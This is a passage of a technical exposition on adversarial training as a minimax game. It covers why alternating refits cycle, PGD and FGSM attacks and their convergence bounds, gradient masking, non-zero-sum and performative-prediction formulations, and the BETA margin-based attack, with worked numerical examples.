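The table gives the losses when every example lies at its class mean and λ = 0.1. The weight starts at 0.1, and both losses include the penalty.

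| Round | Mean after attack | Weight after refit | Loss on the attack just used | Worst-case loss after refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | −2.0 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 1.81 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −2.0 | 0.80 | 2.00 |

Each refit does well against the current attack but leaves the learner with a high loss against the next one. The first refit nearly doubled the worst-case loss, which was only 1.0205 at the starting weight of 0.1. A gradient step of size 0.1 against the same attack would have moved the weight to 0.079 and lowered the worst-case loss slightly, to 1.0161. The attack was correct for the starting weight, and the refit moved the weight in the right direction, but it continued past zero, where the attack should have changed sign.

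Balcan and colleagues prove that the sign reversal is general. If the weight on a non-robust feature (one with |μ_i| < ε) is positive after one round, it is zero or negative after the next, and vice versa. The squared change in the weights per round is therefore at least the sum of the squared weights on the non-robust features. Training could still converge if those weights shrank to zero, so the proof of non-convergence has to rule this out.

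It does so for data with one strong feature, which equals the label with probability p, and many weak features with small positive means. When ε is more than twice each weak mean, the attack reverses the sign of each weak feature's mean and moves it farther from zero than it was originally, as in the example, where 0.1 became −0.2. With enough weak features and a large enough λ, the refitted model always puts a substantial share of its weight on them, and the weights never converge.

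### The same attack inside an ordinary minimisation

The trouble disappears if the learner substitutes the closed-form attack into the loss before minimising:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training. For any given w, the attack is the same as before, but it now changes with w during the minimisation, so relying on a non-robust feature increases the worst-case loss whatever the sign of its weight. They prove that the solution gives such features zero weight. In the one-feature example, the worst-case loss is 1 + 0.2w + 0.05w² for positive w and 1 + 0.4|w| + 0.05w² for negative w, so its minimum is at w = 0. This objective is convex, like the logistic one, so the cycling comes from the refitting procedure and not from the objective.

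Balcan and colleagues prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, though the refits fail to reach one. They also prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which puts zero weight on non-robust features. At equilibrium, the adversary shifts a non-robust feature just far enough to make its mean zero (0.1 in the example), rather than as far as it can. The feature then carries no average information about the label, and Balcan and colleagues show that the best weight for it is zero. With a weight of zero, no other shift can raise the loss.

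At this equilibrium, w = 0, so every perturbation of the feature does equal damage, but only a well-chosen one keeps the learner there. Under the paper's convention that sign(0) = 0, the closed-form attack does not perturb a feature whose weight is zero. In the example, refitting on the clean mean of 0.1 would then give a weight of 1, and the cycle would start again.

### What the experiments found

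Balcan and colleagues tested both procedures on synthetic data with one strong feature that agreed with the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak features, each with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01. The adversary could move every feature by 0.02. Alternating training produced a model with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack, and its weights kept fluctuating. Optimal adversarial training gave 70% accuracy both on clean data and under attack, the same as a classifier that uses only the strong feature.

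They then trained linear classifiers to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart on MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 64/255. Both procedures took five gradient steps per round, so the learner no longer refitted completely. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 80% with optimal adversarial training and about 20% with alternating training. The weights changed almost three times as much per round in alternating training as in optimal adversarial training. At a limit of 96/255, accuracy under attack was around 50% with optimal adversarial training and around 0% with alternating training. At 128/255, both procedures failed completely.

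An ablation varied the number of gradient steps per round. With one step, the two procedures reached similar accuracy under attack. A second step lowered alternating training's accuracy by about 10 points, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20, while optimal adversarial training improved slightly with more steps. Danskin's theorem predicts the agreement at one step, although Balcan and colleagues describe it as surprising. The first step after each attack uses the gradient of the closed-form loss, unless a weight is exactly zero.

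This also limits what the non-convergence proof implies for ordinary adversarial training, where the model takes only one small step per attack. The proof assumes that both players reach their optimum in every round, and Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold with PGD and stochastic gradient descent.

In practice, however, some training does take longer steps against old attacks. According to *Extreme Miscalibration*, the simplest and most common approach for language classifiers is to attack an ordinarily trained model once and add the results to the training set. On the film reviews, doing this with a character-level attack raised accuracy under new attacks of the same type from 20.1% to 37.4%, but raised it by only 3 to 6 points under three word-level attacks. This single round, with clean texts still in the training set, caused no reversal, but most of its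 benefit was confined to the attack used in training.

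## What is minimised when the attack is only approximate?

Danskin's theorem assumes an adversary that finds the exact worst case. No efficient method does this for deep networks in general, because maximising a non-concave function is NP-hard. Practical training uses an attack algorithm that searches for a high loss and stops after a set number of steps. The loss it reaches defines a different function, which can be well below φ, and training may lower this function while φ stays high.

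### The PGD attack

For one image, with a step size α and a number of steps K, the projected gradient descent attack works as follows:

1. Pick a random starting perturbation δ₀ from the box in which no pixel changes by more than ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current perturbation.
3. Move every pixel by α, up if its slope is positive and down if it is negative.
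4. Return any pixel that has left the box to the nearest limit, −ε or +ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K moves are complete, then pass the perturbed image to the learner.

Steps 2 to 4 fit into one formula, in which Π stands for the return to the allowed set:

$$\delta_{k+1}=\Pi_\Delta\big(\delta_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(\theta,\delta_k))\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) performs gradient ascent on the loss L, and is called descent because it can be treated as descent on −L. FGSM is the special case of a single step of size ε from the unperturbed image. A seven-step PGD attack computes seven gradients before the learner computes its own, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

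The attack's steps must together be long enough to cross the box. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, note that 12 steps of size ε/6 can reach the edge from any starting point. When they trained CIFAR-10 networks with that step size, taking more than 12 steps added little or no robustness.

### Do restarts agree?

A gradient-based attack can stop at a local maximum. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images. For a given image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers.

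The perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the box. The loss dipped midway along the straight line between two of them but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much higher maxima than PGD, but they acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist.

The agreement shows that PGD's result depends little on where it starts. It is weaker evidence that the result is close to φ, because every run uses the same method and could miss the same narrow peaks. Their accuracy figures for adversarially trained networks also show that the attack used in training left some damage unfound:

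| Data set | Attack on the trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 95.6% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps, one start | 93.2% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps, one start | 91.8% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Training used 40 steps on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10, so stronger versions of the same attack lowered accuracy by about another four points on each. Accuracy under the true worst case can be no higher than the lowest figure for each data set.

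### How far off is the gradient?

Suppose the attack returns δ̂ when the only worst case is δ*. The learner then uses ∇_θ L(θ, δ̂), whereas the gradient of φ is ∇_θ L(θ, δ*). If the learner's gradient changes by at most C per unit of change in the perturbation, then

$$\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\hat\delta)-\nabla\varphi(\theta)\|\;\le\;C\,\|\hat\delta-\delta^*\|.$$

A small step against the approximate gradient still lowers φ if the error in that gradient is shorter than ∇φ. If ∇φ has length 1 and the error has length 0.3, the inner product of the two gradients is at least 0.7, so the step lowers φ. Near a minimum of φ, the true gradient shrinks, and an error of 0.3 may be enough to make the step increase φ.

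Nobody can measure the distance to an unknown δ*, so Wang and colleagues use a quantity that the attack can compute:

$$c(\hat\delta)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,(\delta-\hat\delta)^\top\nabla_\delta L(\theta,\hat\delta)$$

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is the largest further increase in loss that a linear approximation at the current perturbation δ̂ predicts anywhere in the allowed set. For the ε-box, it equals ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, minus δ̂·∇_δL.

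Suppose ε = 0.1 and two pixels have slopes of 3 and −1 and current changes of 0.1 and 0.05. The first pixel is already at its best limit. The second could still move down by 0.15, and multiplying that by its slope's size of 1 gives a FOSC of 0.15. The FOSC reaches zero when every pixel with a non-zero slope is at the limit its slope points to.

Wang and colleagues assume that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, so a small FOSC implies that δ̂ is close to δ*. Strong concavity means that the loss curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some μ > 0, so it has exactly one maximum. Adding the concavity inequalities at δ̂ and δ* gives μ‖δ̂ − δ*‖² ≤ c(δ̂), so the error in the gradient is at most C√(c(δ̂)/μ).

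They use this bound to prove a convergence result for training. If the attack always brings the FOSC down to c or less, then over T training steps

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\,\|\nabla\varphi(\theta_t)\|^2\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{MD}{T}}+\frac{2C^2c}{\mu}.$$

D is the gap between the initial worst-case loss and its lowest possible value, M bounds how fast ∇φ can change, and σ² bounds the noise from using random batches. The bound holds for a suitable learner step size and large enough T. Training four times as long halves the first term but leaves the second unchanged. The second term is proportional to c, so only a more accurate attack lowers it. Even with c = 0, the result only guarantees that the gradient of φ becomes small on average, which can happen far from the global minimum.

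The restart experiments contradict the assumption of strong concavity for the networks that Mądry and colleagues tested, because a strongly concave function has only one maximum and cannot dip between two high points. Without concavity, the FOSC can be zero at a poor local maximum, so a low value does not show that the attack is near the worst case.

PGD itself has guarantees, but for much simpler models. Mianjy and Arora prove in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* that PGD finds a near-optimal attack on a two-layer network, provided it maximises a modified loss and there is an attack that succeeds by some margin. Their guarantee for the whole training procedure also assumes that a linear classifier could separate the classes.

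### The attack-defined loss

If the attack is a fixed procedure A, then the loss it reaches is itself a function of θ,

$$g(\theta)=L(\theta,A(\theta)),$$

which is never above φ(θ). When the procedure uses random starts, g is the average over those starts. Everything in A has to be settled in advance, including the number of steps, the step size and the way it chooses a start, and A has to begin afresh each time. If it resumes from the perturbation it found against an earlier learner, θ alone no longer determines the loss.

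So g meets the first two parts of the working definition of a fixed objective, even when the attack is poor. Whether the learner lowers it is less clear. When A varies smoothly with θ, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla g(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,A(\theta))+\Big(\frac{dA}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta L(\theta,A(\theta)).$$

Standard adversarial training uses only the first term, the partial gradient. The second term is zero at an exact worst case, as explained earlier, but it may not be zero if the attack stops early, because changing the perturbation further may still increase the loss.

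The toy payoff θω − ω²/2 shows the size of the difference. The attack starts at ω = 0 and takes raw gradient steps, not sign steps, with step size 0.5. The learner is at θ = 0.8, where the slope of φ is 0.8.

| Attack steps | Final ω | Partial gradient | Total gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7875 |

Each attack step halves the error in the partial gradient and quarters the error in the total gradient. In this example both gradients have the correct sign, so a small descent step using either one lowers both g and φ. The two gradients need not agree in general.

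With sign-step PGD from a fixed start, by contrast, a small change in θ leaves the final perturbation unchanged unless it flips the sign of the loss gradient at some pixel during the search. So dA/dθ is zero wherever it exists, and between flips the partial gradient equals the full gradient of g. At a flip, the final perturbation can change abruptly and g can jump. Averaging over random starts smooths these jumps into slopes, which the partial gradient misses.

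### Differentiating through the attack

In *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021) propose minimising g directly. Their method requires knowing which algorithm the adversary runs, and it uses the total gradient, obtained by differentiating through every step of the attack. They say that computing this gradient in practice takes no more than twice the computation of evaluating g.

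The adversary may have several algorithms A₁, …, A_k and use whichever reaches the highest loss, in which case

$$g(\theta)=\mathbb E_z\Big[\max_{i}L\big(\theta,A_i(\theta,z_i)\big)\Big],$$

where z_i contains the random choices of algorithm i. A learner can then descend on g by taking the total gradient for the winning algorithm.

The guarantees require a smooth payoff and smooth algorithms. A small change in θ may move the attack's output only by a proportionate amount, and the rate at which the output moves must itself vary gradually. There are two results:

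- Stochastic gradient descent on g finds a point where a smoothed version of g has a gradient no longer than ε (here a target accuracy) in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴. The smoothing is there because switching from one winning algorithm to another can put kinks in g. The expected value of the smoothed function falls almost steadily along the way.
- If the algorithms use no randomness, a second method lowers g itself at every step until it stops. Each step approximately minimises g plus a penalty on moving far from the current θ, and the number of gradient computations grows only as about 1/ε³ or 1/ε², depending on how one solves that subproblem.

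Because g falls at every step, the second method cannot cycle. It meets all three parts of the working definition, even if the attack is far from exact. But this result is only about g, and we can't infer anything from it about the gap between g and φ.

A longer attack also shortens the learner's guaranteed steps, because these depend on how sharply the attack's output can respond to changes in θ. Suppose each attack step has size s and the payoff's gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance. One ascent step can multiply the difference between two perturbations by up to 1 + sM, so after T attack steps the output can move up to (1 + sM)^T times as far as θ did. With sM = 0.1, this limit is about 2.6 for 10 steps, 45 for 40 steps and 13,800 for 100 steps. A related limit on how fast the output's derivative changes grows like (1 + sM)^{2T}.

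When the payoff is concave in the adversary's choice, the first limit is only sMT, or 10 for 100 steps in the same example. Under strong concavity, the limit does not grow with T. Fiez and colleagues expected exponential growth to be rare in practice. They checked this on networks from their MNIST experiment by running attacks of 20 to 100 steps at four stages of training, and found that the average length of the total gradient grew much more slowly than exponentially. This is reassuring evidence about typical points, but the proof needs a limit that holds everywhere.

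### Why the guarantee leaves out projected attacks

Fiez and colleagues show with a small example that returning to the allowed set can break the smoothness assumption. Take the payoff θω with θ between 0 and 10 and ω between 0 and 1. The attack starts at ω = 0 and takes one gradient step of size s > 1/10, which leads to sθ, or to 1 if sθ is larger. So

$$g(\theta)=\theta\,\min(1,\,s\theta).$$

The slope of g is 2 just below θ = 1/s and 1 just above it. The payoff is smooth, so this jump comes from the projection.

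The usual PGD attack uses projection and sign steps, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Fiez and colleagues removed both for their MNIST experiment. Their attack took 10 plain gradient steps at a learning rate of 4, and nothing else limited the perturbation. They trained a convolutional network for 100 passes through the data, using the total gradient, the partial gradient or no adversary, and averaged the results over five runs.

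Both kinds of adversarial training gave much better accuracy under attack than ordinary training, and training with the total gradient did better than training with the partial one. This held for gradient attacks with other step sizes and numbers of steps, and for attacks using Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients.

An unprojected attack moves less when its gradients are smaller, so a network could lower g by shrinking those gradients without removing the damaging inputs. Training with the total gradient directly encourages this. Because Adam largely cancels the scale of the gradients, the results of the Adam tests suggest that the advantage did not come only from smaller attack steps. The tests don't show how the method would compare under the fixed pixel limits common elsewhere, or on a data set harder than MNIST.

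### One parameter against a restarted adversary

Fiez and colleagues also tested their method on the Dirac-GAN, a GAN reduced to one number on each side. The real data are all at zero and the generator, here the learner, produces a single point θ. The discriminator, the adversary, is a linear function with slope set by ω. The payoff is

$$L(\theta,\omega)=-\log(1+e^{-\theta\omega})-\log 2,$$

and the generator should end at θ = 0. When both players take gradient steps and ω carries over, θ cycles around zero indefinitely. Fiez and colleagues instead restarted ω at a random value between −0.1 and 0.1 before each generator update and let it take 10 ascent steps. Both players used a step size of 0.01. The cycling stopped and θ moved steadily to zero, even with the partial gradient, although the total gradient got there faster.

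Near zero the payoff is roughly θω/2 plus a constant, which explains both results. Ten steps move ω by about 0.05θ, and the random starts average out to zero. The generator's average slope is then about 0.025θ with the partial gradient and twice that, 0.05θ, with the total gradient. Descending either slope moves θ towards zero.

Exact maximisation would not help here, because for any non-zero θ the payoff keeps rising towards −log 2 as ω grows. The upper limit of the loss is therefore the same everywhere except at θ = 0, which leaves the generator no slope to follow. The ten-step adversary provides a slope because it stops early.

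The starting value of ω also matters. In a second version, ω started between −0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.25, and took 100 steps. The generator settled away from zero with either gradient, but closer to zero with the total gradient. By the same approximation, the final ω averages 0.25 + 0.5θ. The partial gradient is zero when this average is zero, at θ = −0.5, and the total gradient is zero at θ = −0.25. With 1,000 steps, these points move to about −0.05 and −0.025, and Fiez and colleagues report that both versions then converged to the optimum.

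Restarting therefore removes the cycle in this game, but the function that training then minimises can have its minimum in the wrong place. In a larger test, small networks were trained to imitate eight clusters of points in the plane, and the restarted method found all eight in each of 10 runs. When the discriminator used Adam instead of plain gradient ascent, 3 of 10 runs failed.

### How g can fall while φ rises

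A weak attack can mislead the learner more seriously. Let the perturbation δ be a single number between −1 and 1, and let the loss be

$$L(\theta,\delta)=(1+3\theta)\,\delta-4\theta\,\delta^2.$$

For θ between 0 and 1, the slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM always jumps to δ = 1. The loss there is g(θ) = 1 − θ, and the learner lowers it by raising θ. The true maximum is also at δ = 1 until θ reaches 0.2, after which it moves into the interior:

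| θ | Loss FGSM reaches, g | Worst-case loss, φ | Where the worst case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Training on FGSM lowers the worst-case loss until θ = 1/3. After that, each step lowers the loss at the point FGSM picks but raises it at a point FGSM skips. By θ = 1 the training loss is zero and the worst-case loss is back at its initial value. A sign attack with four steps of 0.25 would have revealed the increase. At θ = 0.6 it ends at δ = 0.5, where the loss is 0.8.

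Something similar happens in real networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large ε, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces. They were not robust to PGD and did poorly on unperturbed images. At smaller ε, the loss was often close enough to linear within the box that FGSM and PGD found similar perturbations, so FGSM was a reasonable adversary.

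In catastrophic overfitting, the sudden form of this failure, accuracy against PGD collapses during training with a one-step attack, while accuracy against the one-step attack stays high. Unlike in robust overfitting, a stronger attack then succeeds even on the training images, because g and φ are no longer close.

One-step attacks can still be useful early in training. Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs on CIFAR-10 and got a more robust network. They then built a schedule that stops each PGD search once its FOSC falls to a threshold, which drops from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 epochs. Compared with standard PGD training, this schedule raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 40.0% to 42.4% on a small network and from 45.8% to 48.7% on a much wider one.

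Under this schedule the attack algorithm changes from epoch to epoch, so training uses a sequence of losses, each defined by the current attack, rather than one fixed g. Each loss is at most φ, and the later ones should be closer to it. The gains are modest, but they suggest that a strong attack late in training matters more than keeping g fixed.

### When the attack fails for the wrong reason

The same gap between g and φ affects tests of a finished model. In gradient masking, damaging inputs exist, but the attack's search gets too little information from the model to find them. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* demonstrates this particularly cleanly because it leaves the trained parameters unchanged.

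The researchers took an ordinarily trained classifier of film reviews and divided its output scores by a small number called a temperature. This pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing which class is more likely, so accuracy on clean texts stayed at 89.0%. Accuracy under a word-substitution attack rose from 20.4% to 59.3%.

With two classes, the predicted probability p changes with the difference between the scores at a rate of p(1 − p). This rate is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0001 at p = 0.9999, so nearly every trial substitution appears to have no effect. An attacker can undo this by rescaling a copy of the model to give sensible probabilities, attacking the copy and submitting the resulting texts to the original. Accuracy then fell back to 20.5%. The same procedure reduced the accuracy of the model trained with Danskin's Descent Direction to 23.1%, below that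 of the model from plain PGD training.

Sign steps give PGD some protection, since a tiny slope moves a pixel as far as a large one. They do not help if rounding has turned the slope into an exact zero, or if it points in an unhelpful direction. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, list six ways in which a gradient attack can fail, with a warning sign and a remedy for each:

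| What goes wrong | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Use a differentiable substitute for that part when computing gradients |
| Gradients are random or noisy | The loss varies sharply between nearby inputs | Average the loss over the randomness or over small changes to the input |
| The attack returns its last point | An earlier point fooled the model but the last does not | Return the best point found |
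| The attack stops too soon | The loss is still improving in the final steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| The attack targets a simplified copy of the model | It fools the copy but not the real model | Include every component of the defence |
| The search gets stuck on a flat region | It fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss that the attack uses |

The test without a limit is useful because the attack should always succeed. It can turn an image into any other image, including one from a different class, so any failure must come from the search.

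These mistakes are common. Pintor and colleagues cite a re-examination of 13 defences, all published after guidelines for such tests, which found that every one was less robust than claimed. Pintor and colleagues also found that the PGD code in four widely used software libraries returned the last point even when an earlier one had succeeded. In the example with θ = 0.6, two sign steps of 0.5 reach δ = 0.5, where the loss is 0.8, and then δ = 1, where it is 0.4, so returning the last point would halve the reported loss.

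Running several different attacks and keeping the highest loss for each image gives a value at least as high as any one of those attacks gives alone, but no higher than φ. Pintor and colleagues say such combinations appear more reliable, but they found that one of them, AutoAttack, returns the original image when it finds no successful perturbation. This distorts results if the tester then tries the output on a different model. They also warn that a model can pass all six checks and still fail against a stronger attack.

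## What if the adversary and the learner have different losses?

In standard adversarial training, the adversary maximises the same loss that the learner minimises. In many real systems, their losses differ. An attack on an image classifier may maximise the difference between two scores while the learner minimises cross-entropy. A loan applicant who reacts to a bank's credit model wants a loan, regardless of whether the bank's predictions are accurate. In these cases, an exact best response still defines a fixed function of θ, but the gradient that training normally uses may no longer be the gradient of that function.

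### The term that no longer vanishes

Let F(θ, a) be the learner's loss and G(θ, a) the quantity that the adversary maximises by its choice of a. If the best response a*(θ) is unique, the learner's loss after the adversary has answered depends only on θ:

$$R(\theta)=F(\theta,a^*(\theta)).$$

When a* varies smoothly with θ, the total gradient has the same two terms as before:

$$\nabla R(\theta)=\nabla_\theta F(\theta,a^*)+\Big(\frac{da^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_a F(\theta,a^*).$$

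The second term is zero when the adversary and the learner share a payoff. When their losses differ, the adversary maximizes G rather than F. At a best response in the interior of the allowed set, ∇_aG is zero but ∇_aF need not be, so a small adjustment by the adversary can change the learner's loss to first order.

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, work out the missing term. In a Stackelberg game, a leader chooses first and a follower gives a best response, and their interests need not be opposed. Since ∇_aG stays at zero along the follower's best responses, differentiating it with respect to θ gives

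$$\frac{da^*}{d\theta}=-\big(\nabla^2_{aa}G\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{a\theta}G.$$

The leader needs second derivatives of the follower's objective. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff note that many adversarial learning methods are not zero-sum, often because their designers added a regulariser or heuristic to one player's loss, as with the non-saturating loss for GANs.

The term can still vanish when F and G differ, as long as the adversary's choice also maximises F. In TRADES, for example, the loss is the cross-entropy on the clean image plus a multiple of the divergence between the model's predictions on the clean and perturbed images, and the attack maximises the divergence. The cross-entropy does not depend on the perturbation, so the attack also maximises the total loss, and Danskin's theorem applies as before.

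Pixel limits also help because, as explained earlier, a pixel that G's slope holds at its limit does not move. Only pixels strictly between their limits can contribute to the missing term.

### An example with two different answers

Suppose the learner's loss is

$$F(\theta,a)=\tfrac12(\theta-a)^2+\tfrac{\theta}{4}$$

and the adversary answers a*(θ) = 1 + θ/2. This is its best response if it maximises G = −½(a − 1 − θ/2)², which rewards it for hitting a target that moves with θ. Substituting the answer into F gives R(θ) = ½(1 − θ/2)² + θ/4.

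The partial gradient is θ − a + 1/4, which equals θ/2 − 3/4 at the adversary's response and is zero at θ = 1.5. It omits the term ½(a − θ), which equals 1/2 − θ/4 at the same response. Adding this term gives the full gradient of R, (θ − 1)/4, so R has its minimum at θ = 1. The loss is 0.375 there and 0.406 at θ = 1.5.

Refitting leads to the worse of these two points. Against a fixed a, the learner's best choice is θ = a − 1/4, so starting from θ = 0 it goes through these values:

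| Refit | θ | Adversary's answer | Loss after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.375 | 0.383 |
| 2 | 1.125 | 1.563 | 0.377 |
| 3 | 1.313 | 1.656 | 0.387 |
| 4 | 1.406 | 1.703 | 0.396 |
| Limit | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.406 |

Each refit lowers the loss against the current a. The third lowers it from 0.377 to 0.359, but the adversary's response then raises it to 0.387. Small gradient steps end up in the same place as refitting, because the partial gradient is negative between θ = 1 and θ = 1.5, even though R is increasing there. Even a learner that starts at the minimum of R moves away from it, since the partial gradient there is −0.25.

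Small gradient steps lower a different fixed function, (θ − 1.5)²/4, whose slope is the partial gradient. With a single parameter, integrating a continuous partial gradient always gives such a function. With two or more parameters, such a function may not exist.

Suppose the learner's loss is F = ½‖θ − a‖², with two parameters, and the adversary responds with a = (θ₁ + θ₂, θ₂ − θ₁). The partial gradient is then (−θ₂, θ₁), which is at right angles to θ, so the learner circles the origin. A step of 0.1 from (1, 0) leads to (1, −0.1) and raises R, which equals ½‖θ‖², from 0.5 to 0.505. Smaller steps bring the path closer to a circle, and no function of θ can keep decreasing all the way around a circle. This adversary has no memory and its best response is exact, unique and smooth, but a best-response adversary with these properties still does not guarantee a fixed objective unless the payoffs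 are suitably aligned.

### Stable points and optimal points

The same gap between a fixed point and a minimum appears when deploying a model changes the data it receives. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. The performative risk of θ is its average loss on D(θ), and a model is performatively optimal if it minimises this risk. The model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ), so that retraining on D(θ) would leave it unchanged. In the example above, θ = 1.5 is stable and θ = 1 is optimal.

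Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + sθX, where μ is the original bias and s is how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. With squared loss, the stable point is μ/(1 − s) and the optimal point is μ/(1 − 2s).

If μ and s are both 0.2, the stable θ is 0.25. When X = 1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal θ is 1/3. With that θ, the model predicts 83%, but the coin lands heads only about 77% of the time. The optimal model is overconfident, but it pushes the coin further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Its average loss is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model.

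In strategic classification, people change their own features in response to a classifier. Suppose a bank's applicants want a low score θ·x, and changing their features from x to x′ has a cost of ‖x′ − x‖²/(2s). Their best response is x′ = x − sθ. The bank is the leader in a Stackelberg game, and its performatively optimal model is the Stackelberg solution. The bank can instead retrain repeatedly to find a stable model.

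Perdomo and colleagues prove that this retraining converges if sβ/γ is below one. Here the loss is strongly convex in θ with constant γ, and its gradient changes by at most β per unit of change in θ or in the data. The distribution moves by at most s per unit of change in θ, measured by the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most sβ/γ. In the worked example β = γ = 1 and s = ½, so the distance to 1.5 halves with each refit.

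Strong convexity is necessary for this result. If the loss is βaθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and the data at a = sθ, each refit jumps to the opposite end of the range, however small s is. Small gradient steps would take θ to zero, which is stable and optimal.

The distance between a stable point and an optimal one is at most 2ℓs/γ, where ℓ is an upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound is useful only when the data respond weakly. In the worked example, if θ is restricted to values between 0 and 2, the bound is 2, the length of the whole range, while the actual distance is 0.5. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that stable models can be far from optimal and propose minimising the performative risk directly. This can be harder than retraining, because the performative risk can be concave even when the loss is strongly convex and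 retraining converges. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that there can be several stable points.

### Does a stable point exist?

The adversary responds to each θ with a distribution of examples, and H(θ) is the set of parameters that minimize the learner's average loss on those examples. We call θ stable if it belongs to H(θ). A stable θ and the adversary's best response to it form a Nash equilibrium.

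Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a stable point under three assumptions:

- The allowed parameters form a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set.
- The average loss is convex in the learner's parameters, and varies continuously with them and with the distribution of examples.
- The distribution of examples changes continuously with θ.

A continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a minimum, so H(θ) is never empty. Because the loss is convex, any mixture of two minimisers is also a minimiser, so H(θ) is convex. By Berge's maximum theorem, if a sequence of θ converges and the corresponding best responses converge too, their limit is a best response to the limit of θ. By Kakutani's theorem, a set-valued map with these properties has a point that belongs to its own image.

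This proves only that a stable point exists. Training may fail to reach it, and another θ may have a lower loss once the adversary has responded. Someone who expects to keep retraining may still prefer a stable model, because retraining on the adversary's examples would not improve it, but someone who can commit to one model in advance would do better with the minimum of R.

The assumptions also exclude much of ordinary adversarial training. A deep network's loss is not convex in its parameters, and the worst-case input can jump when θ changes slightly. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which such a jump leaves no stable point. In it, θ lies between 0 and 1 and predicts an outcome that is 1 when θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. With squared loss, refitting alternates between 0 and 1, although θ = ½ is optimal. An adversary that gradually puts more weight on difficult examples would avoid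 such jumps.

### Attacking the classification error itself

Users of image classifiers usually care about classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Because this error jumps between 0 and 1, it gives no useful gradient, so the learner and the adversary normally both use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024) argue that cross-entropy is a suitable substitute for the learner but not for the adversary.

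Suppose there are ten classes and the adversary can choose between two perturbations. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and each of the others 0.10. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. Cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so an adversary that maximises cross-entropy picks the first, although only the second causes a misclassification.

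Robey and colleagues also construct a three-class linear classifier for which the perturbation that exactly maximises cross-entropy leaves the prediction correct. Another allowed perturbation causes an error at a slightly lower cross-entropy, about 0.92 instead of 0.97. More attack steps would not help, because the attack has already maximised cross-entropy, which is the wrong objective for finding this error.

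Their alternative is to maximise the margin M_j, the score of a wrong class j minus the score of the correct class. If the largest margin over all wrong classes and allowed perturbations is positive, the attack has fooled the classifier. If it is negative, no allowed perturbation can. The resulting attack, Best Targeted Attack (BETA), works as follows:

1. Start a separate perturbation for each wrong class.
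2. Take gradient steps that raise the margin of that class, returning to the allowed set after each step.
3. Keep the perturbation that reaches the largest margin.

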